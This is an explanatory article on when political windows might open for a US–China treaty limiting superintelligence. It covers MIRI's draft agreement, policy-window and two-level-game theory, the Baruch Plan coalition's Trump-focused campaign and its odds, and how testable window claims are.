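# Windows of opportunity for an international AI treaty: the argument, the evidence and the objections

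## What is a window of opportunity for a treaty?

Several groups of researchers and campaigners want a binding international agreement to restrict the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such an agreement would need the consent of at least the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies operate. Some advocates argue that political conditions, above all in Washington, can briefly favour an agreement that would fail in an ordinary year, and that advocates should concentrate their money and effort on those periods. Political scientists call such a period, when a government is unusually likely to adopt a given proposal, a policy window.

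The concept comes from research on domestic lawmaking. Unlike a law, a treaty requires two or more governments to be ready at the same time, so explaining windows for treaties also requires a theory of negotiation.

### What advocates want governments to sign

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) provides a full draft text with commentary. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of the agreement's executive council. Other states would join to gain security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions.

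The main limit applies to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Coalition members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Companies had already exceeded the higher limit when the draft came out. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model.

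Verification depends on chips because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised processors, which governments can in principle find and count. Under the draft, intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, so the coalition would also restrict some AI research. The halt might last for decades.

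Scher and colleagues insist on a joint halt because they estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. The version they presented at a conference in 2026 repeats the statement about political will unchanged. They propose starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency and confidence-building measures, and having the full text ready for when leaders want it. The plan therefore depends on political will appearing later, perhaps suddenly.

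### Treaty, executive agreement, political commitment

Governments can put an understanding about AI into several legal forms, and the form determines whose consent a leader needs. In international law, any binding written agreement between states is a treaty. American law uses the word more narrowly, for agreements that need the Senate's approval. The president negotiates and signs a treaty, but can ratify it only if two thirds of the senators present approve. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. A party rarely holds 67 seats, so a president almost always needs votes from the opposition.

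An executive agreement binds the United States internationally without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Some executive agreements rest on an ordinary law, which takes simple majorities in the House and the Senate. Others rest on the president's own constitutional powers and need no vote, but those powers cover fewer subjects. A political commitment, such as a joint statement after a summit, has no legal force and needs only the leaders' approval. It is the quickest form to conclude and the easiest to abandon. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and President Trump left it in 2018 without asking Congress.

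Congress would probably have to pass legislation to enforce limits on AI training like those in the MIRI draft, whatever form the agreement took. Private companies train the large models, and an international agreement does not by itself make their conduct illegal.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (the national legislature) decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, while the State Council (the cabinet) can approve lesser ones. A political commitment does not need the legislature's approval. In practice, the Communist Party leadership decides before any formal vote, and the obstacles to an agreement are within the party, the ministries and the armed forces.

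### How a policy window opens

The standard account of policy windows is the multiple streams framework, which the political scientist John Kingdon set out in a 1984 book on the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon treated noticing a problem, working out the options and picking the best one as three separate processes, or streams, that run at different speeds and in any order. He rejected the textbook sequence, in which officials do the first, civil servants the second and a minister the third.

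In the problem stream, people compete to have a condition recognised as a problem that government must deal with. Officials can attend seriously to only a fraction of these conditions. A focusing event, such as an accident or an attack, can draw their attention to one, but it tends to hold that attention only where it confirms an existing worry.

The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, legislative staff, civil servants and interest groups circulate, criticise and water down for years. The proposals that survive look technically workable, fit the values of specialists in the subject, have a tolerable cost and stand some chance of acceptance by the public and elected politicians. Drafting takes much longer than a burst of public attention lasts, so proposals have to exist beforehand. Officials may even be reluctant to take up a problem until they know of a solution. The MIRI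 draft belongs in this stream and is at an early stage by Kingdon's criteria, because it argues that its proposal would work technically but concedes that elected leaders would refuse it.

The politics stream covers elections, changes of government, the balance of seats in the legislature, pressure from organised groups and politicians' sense of the national mood. These give politicians a motive to act. Sometimes an office-holder changes his mind, but often a new one has to take over before anything is done.

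Major change becomes possible when the streams meet: people are paying attention to the problem, a workable proposal is at hand, and those in power want to adopt it. Someone usually has to connect the streams. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes policy entrepreneurs as people who invest considerable time, energy and resources in promoting a change, and who show decision-makers that their preferred solution fits a current problem. Most windows close before anyone has used them, and the entrepreneurs' work is mostly waiting for one to open. In a passage that Cairney and Zahariadis quote, Kingdon wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

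Kingdon also held that some windows open on a timetable. Elections, budgets and the renewal of expiring laws come round at known dates, whereas a plane crash or a freak election result does not. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, sorted Kingdon's examples into four types, and each has a plausible counterpart for AI:

| Type of window | What opens it | A possible case for an AI agreement |
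|---|---|---|
| Routine political | A scheduled event | The US presidential election of 2028, or a summit already in the calendar |
| Discretionary political | One politician's decision | A president who takes up the subject on his own initiative |
| Spillover problem | A related issue already under discussion | Trade talks to which officials add AI |
| Random problem | A crisis or accident | An AI system that causes many deaths |

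Advocates can plan for a summit because its date is known, but they can't predict when an accident will happen, so the best they can do to prepare for one is to have a finished proposal and contacts in government.

Reaching the agenda does not guarantee a decision. Kingdon wrote mainly about the agenda, and later scholars treated the decision as a separate stage. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews this work, including a model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that has two windows. In the agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together. In the decision window, the proposal must get past party leaders and anyone who holds a veto. A US president may open the agenda window by talking about AI in a speech, but a treaty then needs the Senate's approval in the decision window.

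Kingdon studied one government, so his framework needs an addition to describe an AI treaty. The governments in Washington and Beijing must both be willing to accept the same text at the same time.

### Two governments at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a negotiation between states as a two-level game. At Level I, leaders bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each leader has to get that agreement accepted at home. Putnam calls this second step ratification, which includes both the US Senate's two-thirds vote and the informal consent of ministries, interest groups, an army or public opinion. Ratification in this sense is not limited to democracies. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say in the ratification of the London Naval Treaty.

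A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would win domestic approval. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Numbers make this easier to see. Put the strictness of an AI agreement on a scale from 0, which means no limits, to 100, a complete halt to frontier development. Suppose that domestic politics in country A would accept anything from 10 to 40. Below 10 the agreement is too empty to be worth a fight in the legislature, and above 40 industry and its allies would defeat it. Country B would accept anything from 30 to 70. A text at 20 fails in B and a text at 50 fails in A, so the only possible deals lie between 30 and 40. In general, if A accepts the range from a₁ to a₂ and B the range from b₁ to b₂, a deal exists when the higher of the two minimums is no greater than the lower of the two maximums:

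max(a₁, b₁) ≤ min(a₂, b₂)

Here the higher minimum is 30 and the lower maximum is 40, which leaves a band ten points wide. Events can change either country's range. The figures below, like those above, are invented only to show the mechanism.

| Event | A accepts | B accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 10–40 | 30–70 | 30–40 |
| An accident alarms both publics | 25–60 | 35–80 | 35–60 |
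| An accident alarms only B's public | 10–40 | 50–90 | None |
| A elects a government hostile to limits | 0–20 | 30–70 | None |
| A elects a leader whom sceptical legislators trust | 10–55 | 30–70 | 30–55 |
| A's law requires a two-thirds vote instead of a simple majority | 10–32 | 30–70 | 30–32 |

The accident that frightens only one country is the least intuitive case. It raises overall concern about AI but removes the chance of a deal, because B now regards everything A could accept as worthless. The last row reflects Putnam's point that a larger required majority can shrink a win-set, which is why an American president may prefer an executive agreement or a joint statement to a treaty.

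A political window for an AI agreement is the time during which the two win-sets overlap. A window is always for a particular text, so when an advocate says that the window is open, it is worth asking for which agreement. The MIRI draft would sit near the top of the scale, perhaps at 90, which is outside the overlap in every row of the table. An accident that makes a moderate agreement at 50 possible may leave a decades-long halt as far out of reach as before.

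A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If A's negotiator can convince B that the legislature will reject anything above 33, B may settle for 33 even though 40 would have passed. American diplomats used a similar tactic in the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, when they repeatedly warned the Panamanians that a new treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. But a negotiator who overstates his constraints can lose a deal that both sides could have accepted.

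Weak support at home also causes problems after a treaty is signed. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, where a leader intends to keep a promise but cannot get the agreement ratified. A Chinese negotiator who trusted an American president completely would still have reason to doubt that the Senate would ratify the treaty.

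Leaders can also widen the overlap themselves. Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, at which West Germany promised extra public spending, Japan promised faster growth and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices. In each government, a faction already wanted, for domestic reasons, what the other governments were demanding, but it was too weak to win until the summit added outside pressure. Chancellor Schmidt acted reluctant in public and let others push him into a policy he privately favoured. If that pattern held for AI, officials in Washington and Beijing who already wanted limits could use a negotiation to beat their opponents at home, so the talks would help create the overlap they depend on.

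Any claim that a political window is open is an estimate, because no one can look up what each side would ratify. Negotiators are often unsure what their own side would accept, and outsiders have to infer it from polls, votes, speeches and the fate of earlier agreements.

### The technical window

"Window" can also refer to the technical window, the time during which governments could still enforce limits on AI if they wanted to. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this window was open because the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into force at once. They expected the window to narrow as chips spread and algorithms improved. On their account, the political window was shut at the time they wrote.

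Conversely, governments might fully agree on strict limits after a disaster but no longer be able to tell who is training what. Some advances affect both windows. A more capable AI system may alarm voters and generals enough to bring the win-sets together, while the methods behind it reduce the number of chips that the next developer needs and so make violations harder to detect.

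## Why do some advocates see Trump's second term as a rare chance?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the political window for a strict treaty was shut. At about the same time, a few other advocates argued that one was opening in Washington, mainly because of Donald Trump. They pointed to his liking for large personal deals, his open wish for a Nobel Peace Prize and the series of meetings he expected to have with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

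The fullest statement of this view comes from the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small non-profit that the Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi convened in July 2024. The coalition is named after a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Better-connected people, including a former Pentagon official and the chief executive of OpenAI, have made versions of the same argument, but most ask for much less.

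### The argument step by step

The coalition spreads its reasoning over several fundraising appeals and a strategy memo of more than 350 pages. Put in order, the argument is:

1. Only the United States and China can stop the race to superintelligence, and no treaty will work without both.
2. Xi is willing to lead such a treaty jointly with the United States.
3. The decision of the US president therefore settles whether there is a treaty.
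4. Trump is a promising president to persuade, because he likes large bilateral deals, wants a legacy and listens to a few people about AI.
5. American voters favour a treaty.
6. These conditions will last only a short time.

The coalition concludes that advocates should put their money and effort into reaching the people around Trump now. In the multiple streams framework, it is betting on the politics stream, specifically on a window of opportunity that one politician can choose to open.

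Few people dispute that an agreement needs both the United States and China. Brundage and Werner (2025) explain in *America First Meets Safety First* why the United States can't settle the matter alone. Chinese developers usually match the best American systems some months later, and export controls on chips slow them down without stopping them, so China will eventually have very powerful AI whatever Washington does. Some Chinese specialists object to leaving the subject to two governments, though. One expert warned that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, according to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China.

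There is less evidence that Xi is willing. The coalition relies on his repeated calls for global AI governance since 2023, but a leader can make such calls and still reject a particular text. Singer (2026), in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, recalled the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls. Singer considered 2026 a much better time for talks than 2024, but he advised Washington to reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments. If Beijing insists on that exchange, there may be no terms that both countries could accept, even though both leaders like the idea of a deal.

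Some commentators read Chinese motives more hopefully. A Daily Caller News Foundation commentary for American conservatives argued that China's leaders do not want superintelligence and only fear that they need it to compete. In September 2026, the Lowy Institute's *Trump’s Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net* argued that China seems more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in racing to build human-level systems, and that Beijing is growing more worried about the risks. If these readings are right, a credible American offer to stop would remove China's main reason for continuing. So far they are inferences, and only a concrete offer would test them.

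The coalition then quickly shifts its focus from two countries to two people. Guerreschi writes that "it is all in the hands of two men", but this leaves out the domestic half of Putnam's two-level game. Even if Trump agreed to everything the coalition wants, he would still need 67 senators to approve a treaty, or at least a law that binds American companies.

The claim about Trump himself has more support. Brundage and Werner argue that his first-term deals rested more on shared interests than on shared values, which suits a negotiation with Beijing. They add that a US government less committed to defending a liberal international order has fewer disputes with China. Trump said in his 2025 inaugural address that he wanted people to remember him as a peacemaker. He has also said AI might become "the rabbit that gets away", which Brundage and Werner take as a sign that he understands the risk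 of losing control of it.

Trump's interest in the Nobel prize is also well documented. Fortune's *Trump snub prompts furious White House response* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes the administration's bitter reaction when the committee passed him over. But his desire for the prize doesn't always favour cooperation. In January 2026, according to a headline on Fortune's *Nobel Peace Prize* page, Trump gave the rejection as his reason for wanting Greenland. A pre-summit article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, likewise predicted that Trump's and Xi's personalities together could produce either "history-making deals" or disasters.

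Trump's record fits a bilateral deal better than the global treaty the coalition wants. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how his administration attacked other countries and international organisations that tried to coordinate AI rules. The administration also accepted more trade between American and Chinese AI companies. It narrowed official work on AI safety but kept cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), which are the focus of most proposed deals with China.

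The coalition cites 77% support among US voters for a strong international AI treaty. It also argues that Trump's low approval rating, which it put at 35–40%, is an advantage because he needs a popular success. An unpopular president has more to gain from a success, but he also has less influence over the senators whose votes he would need.

### A campaign with a moving deadline

The coalition first planned to bring together non-governmental organisations, and then states, to create a new global organisation for AI, according to the Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*. Guerreschi's early appeal for a broad treaty-making process, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, raised nothing on the crowdfunding site Manifund. In late 2025 the coalition reported a "major strategic pivot" from states to the people who influence Trump.

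In September 2025 its targets were Vice President J.D. Vance, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Pope Leo XIV, the intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard, the podcaster Joe Rogan, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI. The coalition claimed that if three or four of them united, Trump would act, Xi would follow and the race would stop. Later versions of the list added Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The memo contains a psychological and philosophical profile of each target, with suggestions on how to persuade them.

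The campaign presents the treaty to Trump as the "Deal of the Century" and as his personal achievement. The coalition emphasizes that the United States proposed the Baruch Plan on 14 June 1946, the day Trump was born, and says he would finish what President Truman started. Guerreschi promises him "a legacy worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes" and worldwide admiration when he retires in 2029.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI does all this on about $7,500 a month. It lists some 2,000 hours of unpaid work and $70,000 in donations, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy that supports work on AI risk. In mid-2026 the fund told the coalition to expect a further $45,000. During a tour of the US in October 2025, the coalition's representatives made more than 85 contacts, including 23 with officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and spent about $180 per important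 meeting. By autumn 2026 the coalition had "working channels" to four of the twelve people it most wanted to reach. It does not claim on its funding page that any of them has taken the treaty to Trump. The access is impressive for such a small organisation, but a meeting with a company's policy staff is several steps away from a decision by the president.

The coalition has described its window differently from one appeal to the next:

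| Date of the appeal | The window | What the coalition asked for |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "Window closes after 2025" | $60,000 to keep going, $100,000–500,000 for the full plan |
| January 2026 | The first Trump–Xi summit, expected in April | $100,000–400,000 by the end of February |
| Around the start of 2026 | A "critical 2026–2027 policy window" | $150,000–400,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | Any time before superintelligence arrives | $30,000 at once and about $800,000 over 18 months |

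There were some good reasons for these changes. The summit moved from April to May, and a second one in September gave the campaign another opportunity. Even so, the first deadline was wrong by the coalition's later account. In September 2025, just as the window was opening, the coalition expected to shut down unless it received $60,000 by the end of the month. It received $10,000 in October, carried on, and then argued that the best period was still ahead.

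The dates also refer to different things. In September 2025 the coalition said the world had perhaps 12 months before the race became unstoppable, which is a claim about the technical window. A summit is a diplomatic event, and officials can hold another. The broadest claim, that conditions "may be better in 2025–2027 than at any foreseeable future point", is about who holds power. Guerreschi bases it on Trump's instinct for deals and on anxiety about AI among advisers such as Vance and Bannon. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, and Guerreschi doesn't explain why the good conditions would end in 2027. The claim also requires a judgement about every later president, including one who might take office after an AI disaster.

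### Working through the coalition's odds

In September 2025 the coalition put numbers on its plan. It gave itself a 5–15% chance of influencing Trump if it carried out the plan properly, and gave Trump a 10–30% chance of succeeding once influenced. The overall chance is the product of the two:

P(success) = P(Trump is influenced) × P(Trump succeeds, given that he is influenced)

Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.5% (5% × 10%), and multiplying the highest gives 4.5% (15% × 30%). The coalition stated a narrower range of 1–3%, which is a reasonable simplification if the two figures are unlikely to both be at their extremes. Multiplying the middle values, 10% and 20%, gives 2%, the middle of the stated range.

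The meaning of "succeeds" is less clear. If it means that Trump adopts the treaty as his policy and makes a serious offer, China still has to agree, both countries have to ratify the deal, and the deal has to work before the treaty prevents anything. Nobody knows the probabilities of these three steps. The table gives each an even chance, purely as an illustration, assuming the earlier steps have gone well.

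| Condition added | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition's two factors | 0.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| China agrees (50%) | 0.25% | 1% | 2.25% |
| Both countries ratify the deal (50%) | 0.13% | 0.5% | 1.13% |
| The deal works (50%) | 0.06% | 0.25% | 0.56% |

The result is somewhere between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 180. The 50% estimate may be too low for ratification, because a Republican president who really wanted a treaty would persuade many Republican senators to support it. It may be too high for the chance that a ban holds for decades despite secret projects and better algorithms.

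If the coalition's 10–30% already includes all three conditions, their probabilities would have to average 46–67%, even if Trump, once influenced, always made a sincere attempt. That is optimistic by the coalition's own standards. It gave conventional treaty advocacy only a 0.1% chance, arguing that no UN treaty has constrained the superpowers, and this history should count against a treaty led by Trump as well.

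A donor should care about how much the campaign raises the chance of a good treaty. That may be less than the chance that Trump signs one after the campaign has spoken to his friends, because several of the people the coalition targeted were worried about AI before it contacted them and might have raised the subject with him anyway.

#### Does an "essentially infinite" payoff help?

The coalition argues that its campaign is worthwhile despite low odds because success would prevent human extinction, making the expected value "essentially infinite". Expected value is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its worth. If that worth is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite result, so expected value can't be used to rank plans. A campaign with a 3% chance, one with a 0.06% chance and a single letter to the White House would all be equally good. The coalition also applied the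 rule inconsistently. It rated conventional advocacy, with a 0.1% chance of success, as having an expected value near zero, but argued that its own campaign would beat almost any other project even at 0.1%.

The argument is stronger with a finite payoff. If a working treaty would reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, then at the lowest probability in the table, the campaign would save an expected 8 billion × 0.10 × 0.000625 = 500,000 lives, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. With a budget of $500,000, that is $1 per life. Even a small chance of success can therefore be well worth funding.

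But this reasoning works almost as well for a made-up probability. If the true chance were a thousand times smaller, the cost would be $1,000 a life, which is still low by the standards of most charities. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward for your wallet and raises the promise whenever you doubt him. The usual defence is to ask for evidence about the probability that doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. Here that would mean evidence that an outside group has changed a president's foreign policy through his acquaintances, or that any of the twelve targets has changed position.

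Large stakes also magnify possible harm. Guerreschi accepts that a treaty would be good only if it prevented both superintelligence and grave misuse, and also reduced the concentration of power and wealth. He says it is understandable that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that led to authoritarian rule. If the campaign raised the chance of a dangerous treaty as much as the chance of a good one, its expected value could be zero or negative, however large the stakes.

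The remaining argument for the coalition's plan is its low cost. The coalition estimated that conventional advocacy would cost $10–100 million for a 0.1% chance of success, or at best 0.01 percentage points per million dollars. Its own campaign, at the lowest figure in the table and its full budget of $500,000, would buy 0.125 points per million, about twelve times as much. This comparison depends entirely on the coalition's estimates for both sides, so it is a reason to investigate the plan cheaply but falls well short of showing that the plan is better than the alternatives.

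### What better-connected advocates ask for

Other writers also urge Trump to make an "AI deal" with Xi, but they mean very different things by it.

| Source | What it asks for | Would it ban superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | A binding global treaty led by the US and China | Yes |
| Jason Hausenloy, July 2025 | A US–China deal, with threats of cyberattack if necessary | Yes |
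| Brundage and Werner, April 2025 | Verified bilateral guardrails against catastrophic harm | No |
| Mark Beall, May 2026 | One sentence in a joint statement and an official contact on each side | No |
| Cole Salvador, May 2026 | Measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists | No |
| Sam Altman, September 2026 | Shared standards and testing, with oversight | Only while developers fail the standards |

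Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner want the United States and China to keep competing but agree on rules to prevent either side's AI from causing a catastrophe. Each government would check the other's compliance, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Their model is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways of monitoring each other's nuclear explosions. They tie the end of the "current policy window" to Beijing fully mobilising its industry to develop AI, rather than to Trump leaving office.

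Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, goes much further in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), proposing that the US compete hard in ordinary AI products, such as drug-discovery systems, but make sure that no one builds superintelligence. He takes the distinction between these two races from Mark Beall's testimony to Congress. If China refused, Trump could threaten cyberattacks on data centres that broke the ban, though Hausenloy hopes that Chinese worries about AI would make the threat unnecessary.

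This threat would be hard to combine with the approach of Brundage and Werner, who also appeal to Trump's wish for a legacy but would have him open the negotiation in almost the opposite way. They want Washington to reassure Beijing that it has no intention of destabilising Communist Party rule. They warn that China's leaders might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or build an enormous data centre faster than the US could, if they came to see American AI as a danger to their survival.

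Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and now head of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, has had closer contact with the Chinese side. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes the six days the three spent in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, discussing with researchers and officials the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI. On the day Trump and Xi met in May, Beall proposed a "competition floor" in a Townhall article, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The two governments would coordinate on only two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control. The US would otherwise compete without restraint and tighten its export controls. He wanted the summit to produce only a sentence acknowledging the shared risk and an official on each side with the authority to take the work further.

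Beall thinks the Geneva talks of 2024 produced nothing because the US had no leverage, whereas Singer blames the two delegations' different expectations. If Beall is right, tighter export controls should improve the prospects of a deal, but if the Chinese came mainly to get rid of the controls, tightening them could lead to the same failed conversation again. Beall's own account gives some support to Singer's view, since the Chinese officials and advisers he met complained about export controls before turning to managing risk.

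The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, offers an even narrower version. In *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, Salvador (2026) praises the president for taking "major steps" in Beijing and suggests he will have earned the Nobel prize if he makes strong agreements with China. Salvador wants these agreements to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, set standards for acceptable use and place no undue burden on American companies. Trump described his talks with Xi more modestly, as covering "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Next Web, *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*), and the summit closed without a signed framework on AI.

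Altman brought the Nobel argument to a much larger audience. In an interview on 11 September 2026, described in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026), he predicted that the two presidents would share the prize if they agreed on something that "should be easy to agree to". He thought the terms could fit on a single page. They would set rules for development, testing and monitoring that everyone had to meet before going further. The two countries, or an international body, would make sure that neither country cheated or gained overwhelming power. Altman doubted that a ban on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system keeps upgrading itself, would be enough.

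Altman did not specify the standards that would determine how strict his proposal is. The agreement would change little if developers could pass the tests with their present methods. If no one could pass, it would amount to a halt, and the governments would need something like the inspections in the MIRI draft to enforce it, which would take more than one page to set out. Altman is also one of the people the coalition hoped would carry its message to Trump. Nothing in Ma's report suggests that the campaign prompted his remark, and his terms fall well short of the coalition's treaty.

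Other writers took up the idea before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. The Business Times' *An AI deal with China could get Trump his Nobel Prize* suggested starting with cybersecurity and medicine, while the Washington Examiner's opinion article *Tech insiders are building bunkers* asked for a "strong international agreement". The Lowy Institute article advised Australia and other governments to flatter Trump and talk publicly about a Nobel prize. It also suggested that Trump could slow American AI development and look generous without giving up his lead. Many observers believe that Chinese companies stay close to the frontier by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. If they are right, slowing American development would slow China's too. Xi might recognise this, however, and ask for something in return for accepting a permanent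 second place.

Of the people making these proposals, those closest to governments and large AI companies tend to ask for the least. That may be because they know what officials will accept, or because officials listen only to people with modest requests. Either way, their optimism is not a reason to be optimistic about a ban. On the strictness scale used earlier, Beall's sentence would score close to 0 and the coalition's treaty near the top, so Trump could be ready to sign the first and have no interest in the second.

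Some arguments for a treaty don't depend on Trump and would apply equally under his successor. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, by the journalist Robert Wright, reports the reasoning of Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a hawk on China. Harris expects China to find ways around the safeguards on the most powerful American models once companies release them, because nobody knows how to make those safeguards reliable. He thinks this gives Washington a reason to hold such models back, but that doing so is too risky while China keeps advancing. He sees only two options: a treaty that both sides can verify and enforce, or "sub-threshold warfare", meaning hostile action against China's AI industry that stops short of open war. Harris considers verification very hard, but he thinks a treaty will have to be considered.

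## How well does research explain when policy windows open and close?

The Baruch coalition's changing deadlines reflect how much easier it is to recognise policy windows in hindsight. Political scientists have applied Kingdon's multiple streams framework to hundreds of cases, but mostly to explain what governments had already done. This research is much less useful to a campaigner who wants to know whether a window is open today or when it will close.

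### A popular theory with few tests

In 2016 Michael Jones and colleagues published *A River Runs Through It*, one of the most comprehensive reviews of the framework. They examined 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited Kingdon and found 311 that applied his ideas to a case, across 22 policy areas and 65 countries. Most of these used the ideas only superficially.

Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon’s Multiple Streams Approach*, read a smaller sample of 41 articles more closely, drawing mainly on a list that one of the framework's leading proponents had compiled to show it at its best. Even in this group, few connected their findings to wider theories of policymaking, and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's own concepts. Cairney and Jones attribute this to the framework being easy to use. A researcher can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and write a publishable case study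 with "no need for a detailed codebook, to test hypotheses". DeLeo and colleagues, who want to strengthen the framework, warn that because Kingdon's terms are metaphors, researchers can easily give the same term different meanings. The organisers of a 2025 panel at IPPA, an international association of policy researchers, also acknowledged that the framework's low barrier to entry had produced imprecise work.

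The central hypothesis, as stated in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025), is that policy change is more probable when someone joins a workable proposal to the other streams while a window is open. Testing this requires comparing windows that led to reform with windows that led to nothing. A case study that starts from a reform and works backwards will nearly always find a window, because something must have made the reform possible.

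An example shows what this leaves out. Suppose a researcher studies 20 reforms and finds that the streams had come together before 18 of them. That looks like strong support for the theory. Now suppose another researcher searches the whole period and finds the same conditions on 180 occasions when no reform followed.

| | Reform | No reform | Chance of reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window conditions present | 18 | 180 | 9.1% |
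| Window conditions absent | 2 | 398 | 0.5% |

The theory does well here, since a window makes reform about 18 times as likely, but ten out of eleven windows still produce no reform. Donors need both facts to decide how much to spend on a window, but the first researcher has seen only the left-hand column of the table. The common claim that most windows close unused is plausible, but testing it also requires a count of the windows that produced no reform, which that column leaves out.

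To be testable, a claim that a window is open would have to state, before the outcome is known, which text has a better chance than usual, which observable conditions make the window open, what date or event would close it, and what would count as adoption. A probability would help too, because a single failure is weak evidence against a claimed 5% chance. Someone would then have to record how every such claim turned out, including the ones that proved wrong. The Baruch coalition's "Window closes after 2025" met part of this standard by giving a date, but the coalition had not said which conditions would show that the window had closed, so it could easily announce a new one.

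### What reached the American agenda before ChatGPT

One way to avoid starting from a successful case is to count what appears in official documents. Schiff (2023) did this for US AI policy in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*. He started with 66 strategic documents from 2016–2020 that the federal government had collected on its AI website, then dropped a duplicate and two that hardly discussed AI. The remaining 63 included strategies, technical reports, budget papers and international agreements.

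Schiff went through about 2,300 pages and tagged more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions, events, statistics and framings they contained. He called a topic "traditional" if it concerned economic growth, research or national security, and "transformative" if it concerned social and ethical matters such as bias, inequality or human rights. "Hybrid" topics included privacy, safety and transparency, which officials often valued because they expected them to make people more willing to adopt AI. He gave each document equal weight when calculating percentages, so long reports did not count more than short ones.

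Ethics was almost everywhere in the documents but seldom the main subject:

| Framing | Documents that used it | Documents in which it was the most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. It and three other traditional problems made up 44% of all mentions, against about 16% for the five transformative ones. Traditional solutions were also more common, with cooperation (mainly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training accounting for 53%.

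Dramatic events had little influence on these documents. Nearly 96% of the focusing events that officials mentioned were traditional, such as technical advances or moves by rival countries. Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had covered wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars. Well-known warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Schiff left artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, out of his main analysis because it came up as a problem fewer than 63 times, or less than once per document. On this evidence, the danger that a superintelligence treaty addresses was barely on the executive branch's agenda in 2020.

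Schiff suggests that Kingdon's criteria for a viable proposal explain part of the pattern. Officials thought engineers could fix privacy problems, whereas fighting inequality or regulating strictly went against prevailing American values. Agencies also tended to interpret ethics through their existing duties, so the road safety agency looked at vehicle safety and the armed forces looked at civilian casualties. An international halt to AI development would have done badly on all of these measures.

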